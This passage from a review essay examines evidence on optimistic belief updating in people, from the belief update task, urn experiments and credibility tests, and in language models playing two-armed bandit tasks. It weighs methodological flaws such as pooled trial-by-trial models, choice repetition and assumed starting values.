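|---|---|---|
| Bad events, good news | 10.66 | 7.67 |
| Bad events, bad news | 6.62 | 3.92 |
| Good events, good news | 8.71 | 5.07 |
| Good events, bad news | 7.79 | 4.58 |
| Valence part, *v* | 2.48 | 2.12 |
| Direction part, *d* | 1.56 | 1.63 |

Participants in the experiment by Marks and Baines had more room to move their estimates up than down, so unequal room can't explain why their downward updates were larger on average. For bad events, the average estimation error was 14.4 points when the figure they were given was higher than their estimate and 12.4 when it was lower. For good events, the errors were 14.3 and 13.0. Direction looks more important when each average update is divided by the average error. Participants then corrected 62% of the error after good news about bad events and 27%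 after bad news, but 35% after either kind of news about good events. By this measure, valence and direction have equal effects of about 17 percentage points each.

The calculation may attribute some of the effect of valence to direction. Marks and Baines found that participants rated the good events as less positive than the bad events were negative. If people react less to news about mild events, the good events would show a smaller update bias even if nobody preferred lower numbers. In the extreme case, valence alone could add 3.75 points for bad events and 0.49 for good ones, and the equations would still give a direction part of 1.63. An experimenter could check this by matching good and bad events for how strongly people feel about them.

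Both sides of the comparison also have a statistical problem. In a trial-by-trial analysis, Marks and Baines found that the bias was larger for bad events than for good ones, with a p-value below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.) When they compared each participant's averages instead, the p-value was 0.27. Their trial-by-trial model assumed that everyone had the same underlying bias, which can make about 1,900 answers from 51 people look like much stronger evidence than they are.

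Garrett and Sharot later criticized other researchers for this practice, but their own 2017 analysis seems open to the same criticism. Their finding that people update optimistically when good events are analyzed alone comes from a trial-by-trial model that, as they describe it, doesn't allow for differences in bias between people. Their analysis of participants' averages is safer and supports an optimistic bias across good and bad events together, but they report no separate test for good events. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* describes the results for good events as mixed and judges it unclear whether healthy people update optimistically about them, which still seems right.

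### The dispute over neutral events

Neutral events give a more direct measure of the effect of direction. If nobody cares whether an event happens, *v* is zero, and the average downward update minus the average upward update is *d*. Burton and colleagues tried this in three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total. They found lopsided updating that no preference for good news could explain. The results also varied across samples and analyses, which they took as a further sign that the task is unreliable.

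Garrett and Sharot reanalyzed the data in 2023. They count four experiments and 500 people, including an experiment that Burton and colleagues ran but left out of their combined results. The table gives the p-values that Garrett and Sharot report for four measures of the difference between downward and upward updating.

| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 | All four |
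|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian benchmark minus actual update | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.013 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| Actual update divided by benchmark | 0.001 | 0.784 | 0.449 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.704 | 0.324 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Slope of update against estimation error | 0.001 | 0.662 | 0.540 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Only the first experiment gives a significant result on every measure, and its slope result is not significant if no trials are excluded. The fourth experiment, the largest with 200 people, gives no significant result on any measure. That is a good reason to doubt that the effect is robust.

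Garrett and Sharot go too far, however, when they treat the combined results as showing no bias on three of the four measures. P-values of 0.06 and 0.07 are weak evidence of a difference and do not show that there is none. They also label the values of 0.049 and 0.044 "marginal", although both are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The table does not include the main analysis by Burton and colleagues. That analysis compared the updates trial by trial and found a significant difference, but it did not allow for differences between people in the size of the bias. According to Garrett and Sharot, Burton and colleagues justified this omission by saying that the fuller model failed to converge, meaning that the software could not find a stable solution. Garrett and Sharot blame that failure partly on the small number of neutral trials, which averaged seven in each direction.

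Garrett and Sharot's more serious charge about the missing experiment is that Burton and colleagues first included all 500 people in the combined results, then removed the last 200 without giving a reason. They base this on traces in the published code. Garrett and Sharot are a party to the dispute, so this is only one side's account. The omission matters less if the main claim is about the three preregistered experiments, but leaving out the largest sample still makes the combined evidence look stronger.

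For their own experiment, Garrett and Sharot recruited 100 people and asked about 39 events, with base rates centered on the response scale. Each participant rated about 19 of the events as neutral, and the analysis included only those. Neither the size of the updates (p = 0.74) nor the slopes (p = 0.67) differed significantly between downward and upward information.

The other three measures did show significant differences. The median participant made 46% of the benchmark update when the information pointed down and 67% when it pointed up. The median learning rate was 0.58 for downward information and 0.80 for upward information. The benchmark exceeded the actual update by an average of 8 points for downward information and 4 points for upward information.

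Garrett and Sharot describe the first two of these results as the opposite of what Burton and colleagues found, and the third as agreeing with it, so on their account different measures of the same answers show opposite biases. But the formula in their paper subtracts the actual update from the benchmark, so a larger number should mean that participants updated less. If so, all three measures show weaker updating toward lower numbers. Under either interpretation, three of the five measures differ significantly by direction, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that neutral events produce no bias.

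The formulas themselves may create some of the difference. They count the benchmark update as positive whichever way it goes, but count the actual update as negative if it moves away from the base rate. The earlier participant believed the base rate was 40%, put their own risk at 25%, and correctly lowered it to 17.6% on reading that the rate was 30%. The benchmark update is 7.4 points and the recorded update is −7.4, so someone who followed Bayes' rule exactly appears to fall 14.8 points short of the benchmark. Such trials can be more common in one direction than the other, depending on whether people think they are more or less likely than average to experience the events.

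The simple comparison of updates doesn't have this particular flaw, and it doesn't support a general preference for lower numbers. That counts against attributing all of the 1.56 points in the 2017 data to direction, and makes the alternative explanation, that people react less to mild good events, more plausible. But failing to detect a difference doesn't show that it is zero, because an effect of one or two points might be easy to miss with 19 neutral events per person.

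The two camps do not appear to have run a joint experiment, and no meta-analysis seems to resolve the dispute. FORRT, which promotes open and reproducible research, keeps a public record of replications. Its entry for Burton and colleagues lists only the failed replication by Garrett and Sharot.

### Six pitfalls

Sharot and Garrett had already set out their rules for the task in *A guideline and cautionary Note*, where they cite the work of Shah and colleagues and Burton and colleagues as examples of misuse. They warn against six pitfalls:

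1. **Skewed base rates.** The average base rate should be at the middle of the response scale, with the others spread evenly around it.
2. **An unsuitable scale.** Experimenters should leave out very rare and very common events, because people misjudge extreme probabilities, and should allow equal room for estimates that are too high and too low.
3. **No adjustment for estimation errors.** This is necessary even when the base rates are centered.
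4. **No adjustment for other differences.** Good-news and bad-news trials may differ in how well participants remember the statistic, how familiar or vivid the event is, how strongly they feel about it, and whether it has happened to them before.
5. **Too few trials.** Forty events is the minimum.
6. **Inflated degrees of freedom.** A trial-by-trial model should let each participant have their own average update and their own bias. Otherwise it will treat many answers from one person as though they came from many people.

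This is sensible advice, but the studies that Sharot and Garrett rely on do not always follow it. Their 2023 experiment used 39 events, but the analysis included fewer than half of them for a typical participant. In the guide, they cite Marks and Baines as a failure to replicate the pessimistic result for good events, although the main model in that paper is an example of the sixth pitfall.

The list also leaves out several causes of false bias: putting trials in the wrong group, ignoring the nonlinearity of the probability scale, and mistaking random variation for learning. Shah and colleagues had raised the first two six years earlier. The six rules are therefore necessary precautions, but following them doesn't guarantee that any remaining bias is real.

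### News about other people

If the bias comes from wanting good outcomes, it should extend to other people the participant cares about. In *Concern for Others Leads to Vicarious Optimism*, Kappes and colleagues tested this first with friends. Their 68 participants estimated the chances of 30 bad events happening to themselves and 30 happening to a friend they had named. Across both sets of estimates, the slope of the update against the estimation error was 0.55 after good news and 0.36 after bad news. The difference was about as large for the friend as for the participants.

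This result alone has the same weakness as other experiments that use only bad events, because a preference for lower numbers would look like optimism about friends, enemies and strangers alike. The base rates also averaged about 36% on a scale with a midpoint of 40%, although Kappes and colleagues adjusted for estimation errors.

Their experiments with strangers are more informative. In one preregistered study of 470 people, some participants estimated risks for a woman whose name and photograph they had seen, and others for a woman they knew only from a short description. People generally care more about someone they can identify. An optimistic bias appeared in 69.9% of participants who had seen the name and photograph, compared with 59.2% of the rest. Good news called for lower estimates in both conditions, so a general preference for lower numbers could explain why both figures are above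 50%, but not the difference between them.

The effect was small (p = 0.037). Whether the stranger had a name and a face explained about 1% of the variation in the bias. A smaller study with 170 people had found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. In both studies, participants who could identify the stranger responded less to bad news, while their response to good news hardly changed.

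Of the human results, this one is closest to a language model's situation, because a model usually makes forecasts for somebody else. It also shows that an experimenter can test for an effect of valence by changing how much participants care about an outcome, without finding good events to match the bad ones.

### Before, during and after the pandemic

The bias can also weaken when people live through bad times. Khalid and colleagues compared 65 people tested in France during the COVID-19 pandemic with 58 tested outside it. The pandemic group took the test either in the first lockdown, in March and April 2020, or in May 2021. The others took it in October 2019 or June 2022. The optimistic bias was present in 2019, faded in both pandemic samples, and had returned by June 2022. The bias also shrank among 28 people who took the test both before and during the pandemic.

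The change during the pandemic came mainly from smaller updates after good news. The response to bad news did not change significantly, although it did change in the experiments with strangers. A theory in which people simply block out bad news would fit the results with strangers better than the pandemic results.

Khalid and colleagues also fitted mathematical models to the answers. In the model that fitted best outside the pandemic, people corrected a larger share of their estimation error after good news than after bad news. During the pandemic, an unbiased Bayesian model fitted best. The pandemic sample was also more confident in the base rates, which might have made people update more, but Khalid and colleagues adjusted for confidence when they compared the updates.

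Differences in how far participants could move their estimates probably don't explain the change. Participants tested during the pandemic overestimated their risks less often than those tested at other times, but by larger amounts. They therefore had more room to lower their estimates after good news, which should have made them look more optimistic. A fixed preference for lower numbers is also an unlikely explanation, because good news always meant lowering an estimate, yet the bias appeared at some times and not at others.

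## Human experiments with known odds

In the life-event experiments, researchers have to work out how much each participant should have revised their estimate, and they disagree about how. Economists usually study the same bias by telling participants how often each piece of evidence, or signal, is correct. Some also assign the starting probability. Bayes' rule then gives the correct second estimate (the posterior) from the first (the prior).

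Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, used two computerized urns. One held five blue balls and three red, and the other held three blue and five red. In each round the computer picked one urn, and Barron told participants the probability that it was the mostly blue one: 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 or 5/6. The computer then drew five balls from the picked urn, replacing each before the next draw. Participants estimated the probability that the urn was the mostly blue one before the first draw and after every draw.

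Suppose the prior probability of the mostly blue urn is 1/3 and the first ball is blue. A blue ball comes from the mostly blue urn 5/8 of the time and from the other urn 3/8 of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 5/3. The odds rise from 0.5 to 0.83 and the probability rises to 45.5%. In log-odds, the calculation is −0.69 + 0.51 = −0.18. If the first ball is red instead, the likelihood ratio is 3/5 and the probability falls to 23.1%.

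To make blue good news and red bad news, Barron promised some participants £10 if the urn was mostly blue and £0.10 if it was mostly red. Others received £0.10 either way. The two groups saw the same kind of evidence, so any difference in how they used it should be due to the money.

### A weight for each kind of news

Barron took the method of analysis from Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*. For the probability of a good outcome, the equation is

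logit(posterior) = δ × logit(prior) + β_good × (log likelihood ratio of a good signal) + β_bad × (log likelihood ratio of a bad signal)

Logit is another name for log-odds. Each signal is either good or bad, so the term for the other kind is zero. The log likelihood ratio of a bad signal is negative (−0.51 for a red ball), so a larger β_bad means a larger fall in the estimate. The researcher fits the three weights to participants' answers. The table shows example weights and the estimates they produce from a prior of 1/3.

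| Pattern | δ | β_good | β_bad | After a blue ball | After a red ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule (no bias) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 45.5% | 23.1% |
| Conservatism | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40.5% | 26.9% |
| Good-news effect | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 42.9% | 29.0% |
| Neglect of the prior | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 54.1% | 29.8% |

The participant in the last row gives both kinds of news their full weight but treats the prior as closer to 50% than it is. Their estimate rises by 20.8 points after good news and falls by only 3.5 after bad news, which looks like a strong good-news effect when measured in percentage points. The same participant would look pessimistic if the prior were 2/3. The regression can distinguish neglect of the prior from a good-news effect only if the priors vary, which is a good reason to assign them from 1/6 to 5/6. A δ above 1 is a form of confirmation bias, because it means the participant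 exaggerates their prior belief.

After the first ball, the prior for each new estimate is the participant's own previous answer. Random errors in that answer make δ look smaller than it is, through the same regression to the mean that affects the belief update task. To correct for this, Barron calculated what a Bayesian would have believed from the assigned prior and the balls drawn so far, and used only the part of each previous answer that this calculation predicted. Participants then no longer appeared to neglect the prior, while the weights on blue and red balls hardly changed.

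### Intelligence and looks

Möbius and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to have scored in the top half on an intelligence test, then gave them signals that were correct three-quarters of the time. Participants gave good signals substantially more weight than bad ones and updated too little overall. Both biases were much weaker when some of the same people did the task about a robot's score, which didn't reflect their own ability.

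Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people feedback about their intelligence and their looks. After good news, participants' estimates were fairly close to Bayes' rule. After bad news, the estimates were much less predictable and did not properly reflect how strong the signals were. In a neutral control, the direction of the signal made no difference. Responding unpredictably to bad news is different from simply giving it less weight, and an average could hide part of this pattern, since some people might overreact to bad news while others ignore it. Later papers disagree about what Eil and Rao found. Coutts describes a good-news effect for both intelligence and looks, while Barron says it appeared only for looks.

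In experiments about ability, unlike those with urns, people who did well on a test receive more good signals than people who did badly. They may also handle evidence differently. If high scorers update more fully in general, β_good will exceed β_bad even if nobody prefers good news. A control task in which the same participants update about a robot helps only partly, because the robot signals don't depend on who receives them.

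### Dice, weather and a quiz

*Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) compared several kinds of outcome in one experiment with 326 people at New York University. Participants estimated the chance that they had scored in the top 15% on a quiz of math and English, that they had guessed the temperature on a past day to within 5°F, and that two separate dice rolls had come out a certain way. For the quiz, about 30% estimated another participant's result instead of their own. For each event, participants had an even chance of drawing a token that promised $80 if the event had happened.

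The signals came from three cartoon gremlins who knew the answer. Two always told the truth and one always lied, and the computer chose one at random for each signal. A "yes" therefore had a likelihood ratio of 2, and a "no" 1/2. Participants set their own priors and received three signals about each event.

Participants gave "no" more weight than "yes", which is the opposite of a good-news effect. For events that mattered to them, because of the $80 or because the quiz score was their own, the weights were 0.594 for "yes" and 0.782 for "no". For neutral events, the weights were 0.576 and 0.812. Since neutral events also show more weight on "no", the evidence that lowers the estimate, that pattern is an effect of direction. Valence can account only for the change in the "yes" weight minus the "no" weight, from −0.236 for neutral events to −0.189 for events that mattered. This change is 0.047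 in favor of good news (p = 0.55). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.11 to 0.20, which rules out a large good-news effect but not a modest one.

The separate events show why the choice of control matters.

| Event | Weight on "yes" | Weight on "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own quiz score | 0.590 | 0.834 | −0.244 |
| Another person's quiz score | 0.709 | 0.732 | −0.023 |
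| Temperature guess | 0.684 | 0.818 | −0.133 |
| Two dice | 0.476 | 0.821 | −0.345 |
| Four dice | 0.404 | 0.886 | −0.482 |

The asymmetry was larger for dice, which don't involve ability, so the two quiz rows alone are not enough to show that people are unusually sensitive to criticism of their own ability. Möbius and colleagues found an asymmetry in the opposite direction, but their result is open to the same doubt because they had only one control task.

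The weights are also easy to misread, because a δ below 1 pulls every estimate toward 50%. Across all events, δ was 0.914, and the weights were 0.588 for "yes" and 0.793 for "no". With these values, a participant who starts at 20% would move to 29.7% after "yes" and 14.0% after "no", while Bayes' rule gives 33.3% and 11.1%. The participant makes 73% of the required rise but only 68% of the required fall, even though "no" has the larger weight. This partly explains why Coutts found a clear asymmetry in the weights but an average second estimate (33.8%) close to the Bayesian average (32.5%).

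Conservatism in this experiment came from participants leaving their estimate unchanged, which they did after 41% of signals. When they did change it, they showed no conservatism on average. A weight of 0.6 can therefore describe a mixture of full updates and none, rather than a partial update after every signal.

Coutts suspects that the order and mix of signals produced some of the asymmetry. In the last round, participants who had received one "yes" and two "no" signals gave "yes" a weight of 0.305 and "no" a weight of 0.967. Those who had received two "yes" signals and one "no" gave "yes" a weight of 0.863 and "no" a weight of 0.557. Both groups gave less weight to the rarer signal. The events were unlikely, so 63% of all signals were "no" and the rarer signal was usually "yes".

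Coutts looked for this pattern only after seeing the main results, but newer work supports the general concern. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) asked participants to guess the mix of balls in an urn and report how likely they thought each possible mix was. The most common bias was the hot-hand fallacy, which here means inferring too much from a streak of the same color. Fewer participants seemed to favor good or bad news once the analysis allowed for streaks. Some preference-based bias remained, and pessimism produced some of the larger departures from Bayes' rule.

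Coutts proposes that the mix of signals may explain why earlier experiments disagree. This explanation fits a 2011 experiment by Seda Ertac, in which most signals were negative and participants gave more weight to bad news. It fits the experiments by Möbius and colleagues and by Eil and Rao less well. Their signals were balanced on average, so a bias against the rarer signal should roughly cancel out and could not easily produce the good-news effects they found.

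### When only money is at stake

Barron's 222 participants in London and Berlin showed no good-news effect. In all three groups, the weights on blue and red balls did not differ significantly from 1 or from each other. Barron also fitted the equation to each person separately to check whether optimists and pessimists were canceling each other out. He found no sizable group of either.

Responses to blue and red balls can also be compared without an equation, using pairs of mirror-image problems. A blue ball after a prior of 1/3 should raise the probability of the mostly blue urn to 45.5%. A red ball after a prior of 2/3 should lower it to 54.5%, which leaves 45.5% for the mostly red urn. Anyone who treats blue and red evidence alike should therefore give matching answers, even if they don't follow Bayes' rule. This avoids the unequal room to move and the curve of the probability scale, which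 both complicate the belief update task. Barron made 45 such comparisons within and between groups, and none was significant at the 5% level. The groups had about 74 people each before exclusions, so a single comparison could miss a modest effect, but the lack of any apparent pattern across all 45 is more convincing.

Paying people for accurate answers can distort their answers when they also have money riding on the outcome. Someone who will receive £10 if the urn is mostly blue might report too low a probability for it, so that the accuracy payment makes up some of the loss if the urn is mostly red. This hedging would look like pessimism. Barron measured it by asking each participant about 20 events with stated probabilities, such as a random number falling between 1 and 75, and used the results to adjust their other answers. The adjustment changed the level of the estimates considerably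 but had little effect on the weights. Coutts prevented the problem by paying participants either for accuracy or for the outcome, never both.

Barron's main analysis leaves out many answers that moved the wrong way, against the evidence. It excludes the 18% of participants who gave more than five such answers in 25, and 210 of the remaining 910 rounds. Some of these people were probably confused. But a person who becomes more hopeful after bad news also moves the wrong way, and excluding such people could hide the bias the experiment is meant to detect. According to Coutts, a 2018 experiment by Buser and colleagues shows a good-news effect when the analysis takes wrong-way answers into account. Barron's main results were the same in the full sample, so the exclusions probably don't explain them.

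### Good news about the world

News can also be good without affecting the participant's finances or pride. Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether such news is enough to cause motivated reasoning, which here means trusting evidence more because it supports a belief one would like to hold.

In one trial, Thaler asked participants to guess what percentage of children with a certain leukemia survive for at least five years, giving a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message saying that the answer was greater or less than their guess. The message was equally likely to come from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong, and participants estimated the probability that it came from the source that is always right.

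Under Bayes' rule, the message gives no information about whether its source is reliable. The reliable source sends "greater" if the answer is above the participant's guess, and the unreliable one sends it if the answer is below. The participant considers these equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the source is reliable is 50% after either message. Bayes' rule therefore can't explain why a participant would trust "greater" more than "less".

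Across 5,692 answers from 1,521 people, participants rated the credibility of good news at 57.5% on average and bad news at 57.8%, trusting both too much by about the same amount. In the main analysis, they rated good news 0.2 percentage points less credible than bad news, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −1.6 to 1.2. Good news meant a higher number on some topics, such as survival rates, and a lower number on others, such as infant mortality, so a general preference for high or low numbers is unlikely to have hidden an effect.

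The same method did detect bias on other topics. Participants found news 5.3 points more credible when it favored their political party, and 8.5 points more credible when it indicated they had performed better than they thought. The second estimate is less precise, with an interval of about 3 to 14 points, but both estimates are well above the range consistent with the results for good news.

The exception was global poverty, where participants found bad news 11 points more credible than good news. Thaler suggests that politics or comparisons with other people may have affected the answers. The result could also be partly chance, since the experiment covered 11 topics. Leaving out global poverty raises the overall effect of good news only to 0.7 points.

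Participants may not have cared about infant mortality in the abstract. Thaler asked a new group of 167 people how news of this kind affects people's happiness, and 69% said that good news makes people happier. In another group of 303, 36% expected people to reason toward good news and 30% toward bad news. Because these answers are only predictions about other people's feelings, they make indifference less likely but don't rule it out.

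### What the results suggest about motive

Stating the odds avoids several problems with studies of life events. The experimenter doesn't need to know how a participant compares with the average person, and can give good and bad signals the same strength. A neutral version of the task also shows how people respond when neither outcome is better for them. However, the outcomes are often trivial. Coutts raised the stake to $80 and found no effect, but $80 still matters much less than a cancer diagnosis.

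Telling participants how accurate the evidence is may also remove the opportunity for bias. A participant who dislikes a statistic about burglary can decide that their street is safer than most, but would find little to dispute about a ball drawn from an urn. Barron considers the related idea that vague priors leave more room for wishful thinking, but notes that experiments in which participants form their own priors have still produced conflicting results.

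Barron counts three economics papers that found people give more weight to good news, three that found they give more weight to bad news, and five that found no difference. Experiments in which only money was at stake have generally found no good-news effect. Experiments about intelligence and looks have had mixed results, but they include the clearest evidence of the effect. If people gave more weight to any news they liked, a prize of £10 or $80 should have produced some effect.

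Believing that one is clever can be pleasant or useful even if it is false, whereas believing that the urn is mostly blue doesn't make winning the £10 more likely. The split between money and self-image therefore suggests that a good-news effect, where it exists, comes from people protecting their self-image and not from hope in general. Thaler's experiment is the best evidence for this because it used one method for all three kinds of news. The strongest evidence against it comes from Coutts's quiz, where participants had good reason to protect their self-image but showed no sign of doing so.

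This account doesn't fit the life-event results very well either. Not getting leukemia doesn't reflect a person's intelligence or character, yet participants in several of those experiments still responded more to good news. Either the much higher stakes matter, or people need some doubt about whether the evidence applies to them before they can discount it. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by giving people signals about their own health and telling only half of them how accurate the signals are.

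## Experiments on how language models learn from rewards

Some of the earliest evidence that language models favor good news comes from gambling tasks. The model repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and researchers infer how much it learned from each win and loss from its choices, not from stated probabilities. Psychologists call this a two-armed bandit task and often use it with people.

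The usual analysis gives each machine a value, *V*, which is the reward the player expects from it. After a reward *r*, the value changes by a fraction of the surprise:

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

The fraction α is the learning rate. To look for optimism, researchers fit one rate for results that are better than expected and another for results that are worse. Suppose *V* is 50 and the rates are 0.3 for better results and 0.1 for worse ones. A reward of 70 raises *V* to 56, but a reward of 30, which is just as far from 50, lowers it only to 48.

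Researchers can't observe *V*, so they assume the player tends to pick the machine with the higher value, with some randomness. A computer then searches for the learning rates and amount of randomness that make the player's actual choices most probable.

### Claude at the casino

In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024), Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues ran three such tasks with Claude v1.3, an early model from Anthropic. The first task described four casinos, each with two machines that paid either $0.50 or nothing. Both machines paid out 25% of the time in one casino and 75% in another. In each of the other two, one machine paid out 25% of the time and the other 75%. The model visited each casino 24 times in random order, and each prompt listed the results so far.

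Across 50 simulations, the fitted learning rates averaged 0.87 for better-than-expected results and 0.10 for worse ones. People showed a similar but weaker asymmetry in an earlier experiment with the same design.

Taken literally, these rates describe a player who is very hard to discourage. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, one win raises a machine's value from 0.5 to 0.94, and only six losses in a row bring it back below 0.5. For a machine that pays with probability *p*, the rises and falls balance when the average value is

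*p*α₊ / (*p*α₊ + (1 − *p*)α₋)

where α₊ is the rate for better results and α₋ the rate for worse ones. A player with rates of 0.87 and 0.10 would come to value a machine that pays 25% of the time as if it paid 74% of the time.

In the second task, the prompt also included what the other machine would have paid. The model again learned more from good results than from bad ones on the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from bad results on the other machine.

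| Result | Machine the model chose | Other machine |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | Higher rate (supports the choice) | Lower rate (counts against the choice) |
| Worse than expected | Lower rate (counts against the choice) | Higher rate (supports the choice) |

The model had higher learning rates for results that supported its choice, which is confirmation bias. A player who favored high payouts would have had the higher rates across the top row. An analysis with two rates, one for confirming results and one for disconfirming results, described the choices better than one with four. These findings don't completely rule out a preference for good news, because a win on a machine the player passed up is also a missed reward.

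The third task mixed the model's own visits with visits on which, according to the prompt, "someone else played". The model's rates for its own choices were 0.35 and 0.08. For the other player's results, a single rate fitted better than separate ones, so the asymmetry seemed to disappear when the prompt implied no agency. The evidence for this is moderate, because the single-rate version had an average probability of 0.77 and the analysis penalizes every extra rate, which could hide a small asymmetry. Still, the other player's visits are the closest to ordinary forecasting, where a model usually reads about events it did not choose.

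### More models, same method

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) includes a version of the first casino task in a set of psychological tests for 35 models. The researchers subtracted the learning rate for worse results from the learning rate for better ones and called the difference "optimism bias". Of the seven well-known models they discuss most closely, all but Google's text-bison showed a very strong bias. The asymmetry is therefore not peculiar to Claude v1.3, but because the two studies used nearly the same method, any flaw in it would affect both.

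Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, varied the task more, running GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on five bandit tasks for a total of 1,200 runs. They always showed the models the results of every available machine. Half of the runs used a plain list of results, and half added explicit comparisons between the machines. With the plain list, the average learning rate was 0.483 for confirming results and 0.166 for disconfirming ones. With the comparisons, the rates were 0.505 and 0.182.

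The main question was how models judge whether a reward is good. In one task, a machine that paid about $18 appeared beside one that paid $15, while a machine that paid $21 appeared beside one that paid $24. A player who learned the amounts should later prefer $21 to $18, but one who learned only which machine won each pairing would prefer $18. The models later chose between machines in every possible pairing, including the original ones. When one machine had the better record in its original pair and the other had the worse record in its own, an ideal player would have picked the one with the better record 62.5% of the time. With explicit comparisons, the models picked it 92.6% of the time. Classifying rewards as good or bad by their dollar amounts may therefore misclassify some of them, much as sorting by the wrong estimate misclassifies news in the belief update task.

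### A habit of repeating choices

Players who learn little from losses tend to stay with the same machine. So do players who simply like to repeat themselves, and an analysis that ignores this habit can mistake it for unequal learning. To allow for it, researchers can add a term to the rule for choosing machine A over machine B:

probability of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*V*_A − *V*_B) − φ(*C*_A − *C*_B)))

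Here β sets how strongly the values guide the choice, *C* is a running record of how often the player has recently chosen each machine, and φ is the strength of the habit. Suppose φ is 1.5, the machines have equal values, and the player has lately chosen only A, so that *C* is about 1 for A and 0 for B. The player will then pick A again 82% of the time, whatever A last paid.

In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) simulated players who tended to repeat past choices but learned equally from good and bad results. The standard analysis wrongly estimated unequal learning rates for them. The same error seems to have occurred with real people. In an online experiment with 143 participants for each type of feedback, the standard analysis estimated a higher learning rate for good results and, when participants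 saw the outcomes of both options, for results that confirmed their choice. Both asymmetries vanished when the analysis included a history of past choices, but including only the most recent choice was not enough to remove them.

Repetition doesn't explain every human result. When Sugawara and Katahira reanalyzed two older datasets, they still found unequal rates in one. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of nine human datasets that found evidence for both unequal rates and repetition.

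None of the three studies of language models described above included a repetition term. Hayes and colleagues included a term for preferring the machine listed first, but they shuffled the order on every trial, so that term can't capture a habit of returning to the same machine. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process could have produced their fitted rates. They say human experiments had not yet supported rival explanations, but Sugawara and Katahira had published evidence for one three years earlier.

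A habit of repeating choices could account for all three of Schubert and colleagues' results. It can produce the false asymmetry for the chosen machine and the reversed one for the other machine. The other player visited both machines equally often, so the model's habit of repeating its own choices should create little false asymmetry for those visits.

Newer models also repeat their choices. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 search for gold on two planets, each of which paid out 25% of the time. With randomness at its lowest setting, the models switched planets after only 3% to 9% of failures, and in at least 90% of runs they made 80% or more of their visits to one planet. Either a tendency to repeat choices or very slow learning from losses could produce this behavior, and Wang and colleagues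 did not fit separate learning rates for good and bad results. They suggest adding a repetition term in future work. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) already includes one in its analysis of models and people, so the correction is practical.

The tendency to revise estimates more readily after favorable evidence probably varies by task. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models tended to choose whichever option had just given the better result, while people often switched after a rare result even if it favored staying.

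### Starting values and ideal players

The analysis also needs a starting value for each machine. Schubert and colleagues set it to the average reward, and Hayes and colleagues set it to the middle of the scale. Suppose a player starts out expecting 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and has a learning rate of 0.4 for all results. A win raises the chosen machine's value by 0.32, and a loss lowers it by 0.08. A researcher who assumes a starting value of 0.5 would need rates of 0.64 for the win and 0.16 for the loss to match those changes, so the player would look strongly optimistic despite learning at the same rate from both.

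Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, found that the starting value assumed for human participants can change the result. When they assumed a middle starting value in a task with monetary gains, the learning rates for good and bad results did not differ significantly. When they estimated each person's starting value from the data, participants learned more from bad results. A language model's starting value for an imaginary slot machine's payout is also unknown, so researchers should estimate it too.

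Schubert and colleagues' own follow-up gives a further reason for doubt. They trained small neural networks from scratch to earn as much as possible in the same three tasks. The networks did better than both Claude and people, and analysis of their choices showed the same three patterns. Schubert and colleagues conclude that unequal updating is rational in these tasks.

However, they also expect networks trained this way to play approximately as a Bayesian would, and a Bayesian gives wins and losses equal weight here. If every win rate is equally likely at the start, a Bayesian who has seen *n* results from a machine moves its estimate 1/(*n* + 3) of the way toward the next result, whether that is a win (100%) or a loss (0%). A first win raises the estimate from 50% to 67%, and a first loss lowers it to 33%. If near-ideal players still look optimistic in the analysis, the fitted learning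 rates may reflect how they choose machines rather than what they believe about them.

### When unequal rates pay off

Unequal learning rates, if they are real, can help a learner earn more rewards. Hoxha and colleagues simulated 1,000 players evolving over 200 generations, with the worst players dropping out and the best leaving extra copies. In six of the seven settings where the machines' payout probabilities stayed fixed, players evolved a higher learning rate for good results in every run. In the seventh, where the machines paid out 45% and 95% of the time, a higher rate for bad results evolved in 64% of runs. A higher rate for bad results also evolved in every run when the machines swapped payout probabilities 31 times in 160 trials. Losses are more informative when they are rare or when they indicate that the better machine has changed.

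*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* explains the advantage using the example of a player who treats a machine's 60% chance of reward as 70%. This widens the gap from a 40% alternative, so a player whose choices are partly random picks the better machine more often. The gap can widen considerably when the player sees both machines' results. With a learning rate of 0.3 for confirming results and 0.1 for disconfirming ones, a player who keeps choosing the 60% machine will come to value it at 82% on average and the 40% machine at 18%.

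That player will choose well but overestimate by 22 percentage points how often the favorite machine pays. The same rates can also keep a player who settles on the worse machine from switching, because that machine will seem to pay 67% of the time and the better one 33%. A rule that scores well in a bandit task can therefore be a poor rule for revising a forecast.

### When choices and stated beliefs differ

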